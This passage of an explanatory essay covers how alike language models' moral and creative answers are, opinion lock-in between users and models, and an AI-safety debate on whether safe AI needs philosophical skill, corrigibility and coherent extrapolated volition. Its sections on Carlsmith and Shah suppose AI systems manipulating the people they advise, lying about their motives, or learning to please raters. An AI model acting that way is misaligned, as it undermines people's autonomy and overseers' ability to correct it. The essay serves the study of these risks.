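Among essays with the same main argument, the models' supporting points also varied less, with 9.1% unique compared with 41.0% of the human writers'. People more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models tended to make general statements that were hard to dispute.

The gap in main arguments is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The newspaper invited its writers, presumably to get different views, so they were more varied than nine ordinary people would be. The researchers also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which removed its rarer ideas. They measured only variety, so an unusual argument counted in the humans' favour even if it was bad.

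The best-known claim of this kind is older and more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the original data, collected their own, and found one dominant metaphor, the river, with a long tail of others. The original study had scored how similar the answers were and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared them with answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs passed the study's threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so part of the effect survived.

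The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and people have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Later work has filled part of this gap. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words instead of using similarity scores. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, their answers were more concentrated than people's. But when they were asked for a virtue, the most common answer, honesty, came up only 23% of the time,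 the lowest share for any top answer in the study.

### Whether people's opinions narrow too

How much uniform essays matter depends partly on whether they influence readers. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, such as one about parents' right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, simulated people exchanged ratings and reasons with one another and, in most runs, with an AI adviser. The study then measured how far the adviser had moved the average rating on a five-point scale.

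A neutral adviser moved opinions by 0.07 in mixed groups and by 0.12 in groups of similar people, where it pulled them towards the middle. An adviser that disagreed and knew the person's background, such as their religion, had a much larger effect, 0.21 in mixed groups. The neutral adviser may be good for a group that would otherwise talk itself into an extreme view, but if it pulls many different groups towards one middle position, it also removes differences between them. Language models played all the people, and simulated respondents have a narrower and tidier range of opinions than real ones, as with the simulated philosophers whose views were too closely correlated.

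Lock-in is the loop in which AI models learn people's beliefs and teach them back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about when this loop gets out of control.

Suppose that 100 users and a model are all estimating the same quantity, and that each user keeps gathering evidence. The model takes in each user's belief at a tenth of its stated confidence, so it gains ten users' worth of confidence in total. Each user then takes in the model's belief at a tenth of its confidence, which is one user's worth. Each round trip returns as much confidence as went in. If trust on either side is any higher, confidence grows with each round trip, and the users become more and more certain and settle on a false value, however much evidence they gather. This happens whenever the number of users, multiplied by the model's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the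 model, is greater than 1.

The proof assumes that users never notice their own opinions coming back to them, and that trust doesn't fall as the number of users grows, though Qiu and colleagues admit that it usually does. In their simulation, 100 copies of a small model repeatedly consulted an adviser that summarised their own views, and on four political and social topics they converged on one extreme or the other. The copies couldn't learn anything new about the topics, so there was little to move them away from the extremes.

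The researchers also looked at about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. The trend in the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of three dates when a newer version replaced an older one. Over the whole year, the range narrowed among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards narrowing, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as early-stage. The data also cover only what people typed, and someone can ask about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them.

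### Models that disagree

A choice of models is of little use unless their moral answers differ, and Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady, suggests that they do. It gives models 100 dilemmas in the form of requests, such as one from a sales manager who wants confidential customer data before a deadline. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Anthropic's Claude models leaned most towards duties and rules. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that broke such a rule, and often refused tasks rather than be dishonest. Grok 4.2, from xAI, leaned most towards judging actions by their results and carried out requests that other models refused. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most when instructed to reason from rules or from results. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and went by what the user wanted.

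Three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored the answers by majority vote, so the judges may share blind spots with the models they judged. The test measures which requests a model will carry out. Two models that act differently may still offer the same arguments to someone writing an essay, so the results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues.

Differences between models help only people who encounter them. Someone who uses one model every day gets one company's moral choices. The Decoder suggests that moral character is becoming a product feature. If people pick the model whose morals they already like, society will keep several moral outlooks, but each user will hear mostly agreement.

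### When agreement is a good sign

Nearly everyone agrees that you should save a child drowning in a pond, and there is little reason for a model to invent a dissenting view just for variety. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that models tended to agree with people in clear cases, which is no cause for concern. In ambiguous cases, most of the models were uncertain, but a few large commercial ones shared clear preferences. That agreement needs an explanation, because the cases themselves don't seem to account for it.

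The more independently people or models reach a view, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose that five advisers, each right 80% of the time, all say that factory farming is wrong, and that you began undecided. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is about 99.9%. If they are copies of one model and make the same errors, it is 80%. For real models the chance is somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

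It also helps to look at people's reasons. If some people oppose factory farms because of the animals' pain, others because of disease and others on religious grounds, their shared view can still have support if any one argument fails. If they all learned the same argument from the same model, a single good objection could leave all of them without a reason for their view. People who agree for good reasons should also be able to state the strongest case against their view, as Singer did when he set out the objections to his.

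### What might help

**Asking several models.** Voting among models does little to correct errors they share, as the results on Colombian law show. But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, so a set of models may be more useful for generating possible answers than for voting on them. The same seems to hold for arguments. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a typical model asked for varied answers produced about half of the human writers' main arguments, and five models together produced 74%. The user then has to judge the arguments, since the number of models that offer one is little evidence of its quality.

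A user who consults many models should also expect them to disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. So a split does not show that the advisers are unreliable. When models share their errors, a unanimous answer can be more misleading than a split.

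**Prompting for diversity.** When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But 40% to 52% of the arguments matched nothing a human writer had said. Some of these may be good new ideas and others padding, and the researchers did not assess which. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording a request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model to avoid whatever most models would say. Their two strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase could be due to chance. Such prompts are easy to use, and a company could add them to its product for everyone, but they seem better at making the most common answer less dominant than at producing many new ones.

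**Forming a view before asking.** If the 101 members of the assembly write down their verdicts before they consult the model, and the assembly counts those first votes, it keeps its 98% majority. Members can still use the model afterwards for their own decisions. The calculation gives a strong reason to form a view first, but real people may behave differently. Someone who has committed to a verdict may defend it against good objections, and someone who knows that a model's answer is coming may not try very hard. Writing down reasons along with the verdict would at least let other members see how much thought went into it.

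**Showing minority arguments.** Models can easily supply well-known minority views, but they are more likely to miss rare arguments. When prompted for diversity, the five models in the study by Kim and colleagues found 98% of the arguments that more than one human writer had made, but only 68% of those that a single writer had made. Current training may make models miss more of these rare arguments. All six automatic judges in the study tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unusual ones, and developers use similar judges to train models.

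The number of dissenting views people see may also matter. Sasahara and colleagues cite an experiment with panels of AI advisers in which a single dissenter made people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement confused them. If Grisold and Schneider are right that disagreement is most effective when it fits the listener's background, then tailoring a neglected argument to someone is the best way to get them to consider it, but also a good way to manipulate them. An assembly could reduce this risk by showing every member the same minority arguments, each written by someone who holds the view. If members voted before and after reading them, comparing the votes would show whether the arguments had changed anyone's mind.

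## Deciding whether safe AI must itself be good at philosophy

In an assembly that reads minority arguments and then votes, people still make the final judgment. AI systems that do more work on their own will have to settle some moral questions themselves, because nobody is there to ask or nobody could understand the question. Suppose an AI system runs a charity's fundraising, with instructions to be honest with donors. Its training covered lies and missing figures, but not whether it may search a million true stories for the one most likely to make a particular donor give. To follow its instructions, the system has to work out what honesty requires in a case its makers did not foresee, much as a philosopher does when testing a concept against a strange example.

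Metaphilosophical competence is knowing how to do philosophy well, including how to recognise progress in it. An AI system that lacks this competence could have sensible views about everyday honesty but extend them badly. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much metaphilosophical competence a safe system needs.

### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long argued that a good outcome from AI depends on philosophy. Put together from several of his posts, the argument runs roughly like this:

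1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to philosophical questions that people find very hard.
2. Advanced AI will lead people or machines to act on some of these questions, and some of their mistakes will be permanent.
3. Nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to specify it for a machine.
4. Every known way around these problems could easily fail.
5. Therefore, AI may well go badly even if developers solve their other problems.

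Dai's example of a permanent mistake is people using AI to lock in their present values, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology. He contrasts this with bad economic policies, which a country can probably recover from. As for the third premise, the proof assistant Isabelle can check a proof because people have written down what counts as a valid step, and nobody has done this for philosophy. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that doing so may take at least several decades, judging by progress in fields like the philosophy of mathematics.

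In support of the fourth premise, Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, lists five ways that things could still go right:

- People solve the important philosophical problems first and program in the answers.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AI systems learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulations of them.
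- Humanity halts technological progress some time after developing AI but before settling space, and works on the questions for as long as it takes.
- AI systems accept correction from their users, and enough of those users care about getting philosophy right.

A reader objected that lists like this only show the limits of the author's imagination. Dai answered that years of looking for an easy solution without finding one are some evidence that the problem is hard. Still, if each of the five difficult routes had a 20% chance of working and they failed independently, there would be a 67% chance that at least one worked. But they probably would not fail independently, since all of them depend on people being able to recognise good philosophy.

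Another reader asked whether the answers have to be right, or only good enough for a pretty good future. Dai accepted a significant chance that good-enough answers will turn out to be easy to find, but he did not want to rely on it.

### Which problems can wait

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, accepts a narrower version of the claim that AI safety is a philosophical problem. He does not think developers need to build an AI system that they could trust to revise its own values without limit and then run the world according to them. Building one could require getting its values almost exactly right. He would rather developers built systems that follow instructions, do not turn against people, and help civilisation deal with later problems.

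Carlsmith also rejects an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI safety. Yudkowsky claimed that nobody could even build a machine that maximised the number of paperclips, because it would end up making borderline objects that it counted as paperclips but we did not. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a system puts on it. The fundraising system puts great pressure on "honest" if it looks for the most profitable message that still qualifies, but much less if it writes ordinary letters and avoids dishonest ones.

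He thinks many other questions can wait and that the priority now is to take the next few steps well. The most dangerous things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to classify as wrong without sophisticated philosophy. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, about whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person, and these mistakes can do harm without putting the world permanently on the wrong path.

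Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Suppose an AI system knows Maya well enough to predict that she will give her savings to famine relief if it first shows her a photograph of a hungry child, and will keep them if it first mentions her brother's roof. It has to present one of these first, and if it asks her which order would be fair, the way it explains the choice will influence her answer too. Carlsmith thinks that people poorly understand where persuasion becomes manipulation, that highly capable systems will constantly face cases unlike any in human experience, and that some of these will be too complicated to explain to us. If AI systems ended up systematically manipulating people, he would count it as a permanent catastrophe.

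He would put off most of the subtle philosophy until trustworthy AI systems can help with it, but not the question of manipulation, because those systems will already be able to manipulate the people they help. In the trolley experiments, a 2022 chatbot could already change people's verdicts without most of them realising it, which supports his view of the timing.

Carlsmith concludes that AI systems must be both able and disposed to do the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. He calls it "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively right way to extend our moral concepts to questions such as whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. We may still care that a system extends our values in our way, even if we cannot say what our way is. The system would then have to learn our way of reasoning much as a child learns a culture, since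 it could not discover that way of reasoning as it might discover a proof.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree. He thinks developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole mixture of traditions, and he finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had already conceded that asking whose philosophy a system should learn is like asking whose values it should serve, but he leaves both questions open.

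### AI that accepts correction

An AI system is *corrigible* if it helps the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about building corrigible AI. If people stay in control and enough of them care about hard philosophical questions, they can work on those questions later, with the system's help.

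Dai replied that the people might not stay fit to give corrections. Someone could use AI to corrupt other people's values deliberately, or a system could do so by accident, perhaps just through the questions it asks. Shah saw deliberate corruption mainly as a matter of incentives and policy. He expected careful overseers to warn the system about accidental corruption, and said it could hold back risky questions until it had helped people understand the danger. Dai doubted that overseers would be in charge, since companies compete to give users what they ask for. If overseers did have that much power, he thought it might corrupt them.

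A corrigible system therefore needs less philosophy, but it still needs some. A system that defers to Maya must avoid first changing what she thinks in ways she would object to. The main dispute is whether a rough idea of manipulation is enough for this. It may well be enough for ordinary conversations, where a system can present both considerations and tell her that their order might matter. It is less likely to be enough for a system that can predict her reaction to every possible wording.

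An AI that defers to people will also act on their moral errors. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. A perfectly corrigible system working for English merchants in 1687 would have made the slave trade more efficient. But a system that overrode its users whenever it judged them wrong would be dangerous if its own judgment were bad, and in 1687 most people would have had no way to tell whether it was.

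### Time to reflect, or a prediction of what reflection would conclude

A *long reflection* is a period in which humanity, perhaps with help from AI, works on these questions before doing anything irreversible such as settling space. Dai got the idea that it could last thousands or millions of years from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, and thinks we will probably need at least a hundred years. Everyone would have to hold off on irreversible actions, including those who expected to gain from them. People would also need to keep their judgment sound throughout, and the simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest that they might still not agree in the end.

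In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a faster alternative to waiting for people to reflect. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up closer together. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

The proposal respects people's values more than programming in a moral theory would, and the system could start at once. But someone has to define the improved version of each person. Maya might give more if she knew more about famine relief, but less if she had also spent ten more years close to her brother. The system has to decide which of these changes would make her wiser and which would only make her different, and that is a philosophical question. In the formal model of equilibrium, whether Maya kept her judgment about Lisa depended on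 the weights, and the designers would be choosing something like those weights for everyone.

No one could check the prediction against what the improved people said either, because they would not exist, whereas real people could reject the result of a long reflection. One commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, another of Dai's posts, argues that the first powerful AI systems should not and need not pursue extrapolated volition, and that there will be time for good philosophy as long as those systems leave people with their influence over the future.

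### Whether the skill comes by default

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes an optimistic comparison with evolution. He points out that our ancestors did not survive by having true views about free will, but evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which also turned out to work on philosophy. A superintelligent machine might likewise develop philosophical skill as a by-product, and developers, unlike evolution, can also aim for it directly. He puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He admits that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, in which case bad starting points would stay bad, as with a bigot who becomes more consistent by giving up his one decent judgment.

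Dai compared philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators were bad at. Good training examples of philosophy are scarce, and much of what people label as philosophy is unhelpful. Developers could improve the drawing of hands by taking more photographs, and anyone can spot a hand with six fingers. But experts need a long time to produce more good philosophy, and they cannot easily tell whether a system has got better at it.

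Image generators have since become much better at drawing hands, as Dai later acknowledged. This fits his explanation because feedback on hands was quick, so the improvement is only weak evidence about philosophy. The results on rating conceptual arguments are more relevant. Newer and larger models generally did better, although nobody seems to have trained them specifically for the task.

One commenter expected people to notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and to refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But the public may not notice, since users have called a flattering chatbot "objective" and rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above a philosopher's. Dai also expects companies to spend far more on technical skill than on philosophy. Shah suspected that the gap between AI systems' technical and philosophical ability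 might shrink anyway, because people are only barely capable of philosophical progress and AI systems have more room to improve on them.

### The competition on wisdom and philosophy

In 2024, AI Impacts held a competition with $25,000 in prizes for essays on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* described wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan can be clever without being wise if each step follows from the last but the plan as a whole no longer serves its goal.

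AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition drew 90 entries and that Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000. Laine distinguishes *direct optimisation*, which solves a problem by searching through alternatives on the spot, from *amortised optimisation*, which applies the results of past effort, as when a cook follows a recipe that a family has improved over generations. He argues that much of wisdom is amortised, so it matters most when the world changes slowly. AI may reduce its importance by speeding up change, though his model suggests that wisdom will never become useless. AI could help people avoid strategic errors by simulating the results of their plans, but Laine thinks it would be less able to correct a mistaken way of seeing the whole problem.

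Language models are products of amortised optimisation, because their training stores patterns from a large amount of past human thought. If Laine is right, they could be wise about familiar disputes but fail in new situations, which are what worry Dai.

The judges admired the essay but had doubts. Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on how AI systems make decisions, trusted Laine's careful reasoning but found no big original idea and no coherent overall story. The philosopher David Manley questioned the link between wisdom and stored solutions. He argued that arrow-makers who follow a traditional method are wise if they know that generations have tested it and that they are unlikely to do better, but people who copy a harmful custom out of superstition also use stored solutions, without being wise. Manley was judging the original submission, which made a bolder claim than the revised version.

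His other worry applies to every project of this kind. Laine thinks wisdom typically rests on reasons that people cannot easily spell out. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, argued that we should not want this from early AI systems, because people need to be able to check their reasons. Manley agreed, and was hesitant about having AI systems reach philosophical conclusions for us. He was more hopeful about systems that improve human thinking, which need not be wise themselves. Pensatura would count as one if people actually inspect its stored arguments.

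Thane Ruthenis, who came second, tried to formally define philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately. Judges thought this captured one thing that philosophers do, but that other theorists do too. This gives some support to Dai's premise that nobody yet knows how to specify good philosophy. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, came away more convinced that big theoretical insights into automating philosophy are extremely hard to find, but more optimistic about narrower projects.

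### Training and testing

Most of the proposals for training AI to be good at philosophy rely in some way on people recognising good philosophy. The table compares five proposals, the first three of which come from Chris Leong's competition entry.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train a model to copy people whom the developers consider wise | Someone has to choose the people, who may have no experience of the new problems |
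| Examples and feedback | Train a model on good reasoning and on ratings of its own attempts | Good examples are scarce, and a model may learn to please the raters |
| Principles | Work out what wisdom is, then build a system that gives advice accordingly | Nobody has an adequate account of wisdom |
| Escalating ladder | Philosophers grade models, and the best models grade the next generation | Mistakes in grading can build up |
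| Shulman's plan | Find the way of reasoning that does best on questions with checkable answers, then use it on the others | What works for facts may not work for ethics |

If developers rely on examples, Carlsmith would favour records of real decisions in which people extended a principle to a new case, rather than academic papers. Gabriel Recchia, who won another of the top prizes, suggested datasets for related skills, such as spotting errors and misleading statements, which philosophers could help build without access to the latest models.

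The escalating ladder that Bentham's Bulldog describes relies on people usually being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Repetition makes this risky, because if each round had a 95% chance of preserving the original philosophers' standards, those standards would survive ten rounds only about 60% of the time. The counterexample game also gives reason to doubt the second rung, because Claude Opus 4.5 judged its own counterexamples much more leniently than people did.

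Under Carl Shulman's plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to simplicity or to intuitions about cases. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the winner the questions whose answers can't be checked, so nobody would have to grade philosophy. But if the winner is the system that most prefers simple theories, it might respond to a question about famine relief by keeping Singer's principle and discarding the judgment about Lisa. Its success at forecasting would not show that this was right. One small warning sign is that extra reasoning, which companies probably train mostly on mathematics and code, barely improved models' judgment of arguments. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good habits may not carry over, but thinks the plan comes about as close to the right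 answers as we can get.

Cotton-Barratt suggests a test in which researchers withhold known answers from a model. For example, they could ask a model trained only on text from before 1913 whether knowledge is just justified true belief, and see if it finds the kind of counterexample that Edmund Gettier published in 1963. These historical models are still too weak for a failure to mean much, and a success would show inventiveness more than good judgment. Carlsmith also proposes letting AI systems reflect on their own values, and perhaps change them, inside a secure test environment, to see what values they end up with.

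### Whether to work on it early

Cotton-Barratt argues for starting now because two systems of equal general ability could differ in wisdom, so people can try to make wisdom grow faster than cleverness. Carlsmith adds that developers will use AI systems for safety research well before those systems are superintelligent, so it matters when AI systems become good at philosophy. Dai fears that once AI systems surpass people at nearly everything except philosophy, it will be too late to stop.

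The work could also backfire. Another entry in the competition proposed training models to combine information from separate sources, on the ground that philosophy depends on this skill. Nguyen guessed that the training would advance dangerous abilities more than it would improve philosophy. And if Shah is right that corrigible systems can help with the problem later, researchers might do more good now by working to make systems corrigible.

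Some of these disagreements could be tested. Researchers could track experts' blind ratings of models' philosophical arguments alongside the models' scores in mathematics and programming. If philosophy fell further behind with each generation, that would support Dai's view. If it caught up without special training, that would support those who expect philosophical skill to develop by default. To test the ladder, philosophers could regrade a sample from its higher rungs. A growing difference between their grades and the models' would mean that the method was drifting.

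Shah's position needs a different test. After an AI system helped people with a decision, researchers could tell them how it chose its wording and what it left out, then ask whether they still stood by the result. If most did, even when the system was far better than people at predicting reactions, a rough definition of manipulation would probably be enough. If many felt tricked, developers would need a better definition before relying on human correction. Researchers could also check whether a system like the charity's fundraiser stops to ask before it starts choosing a different story for each donor. A system that notices unfamiliar cases can leave more of the philosophy to people.
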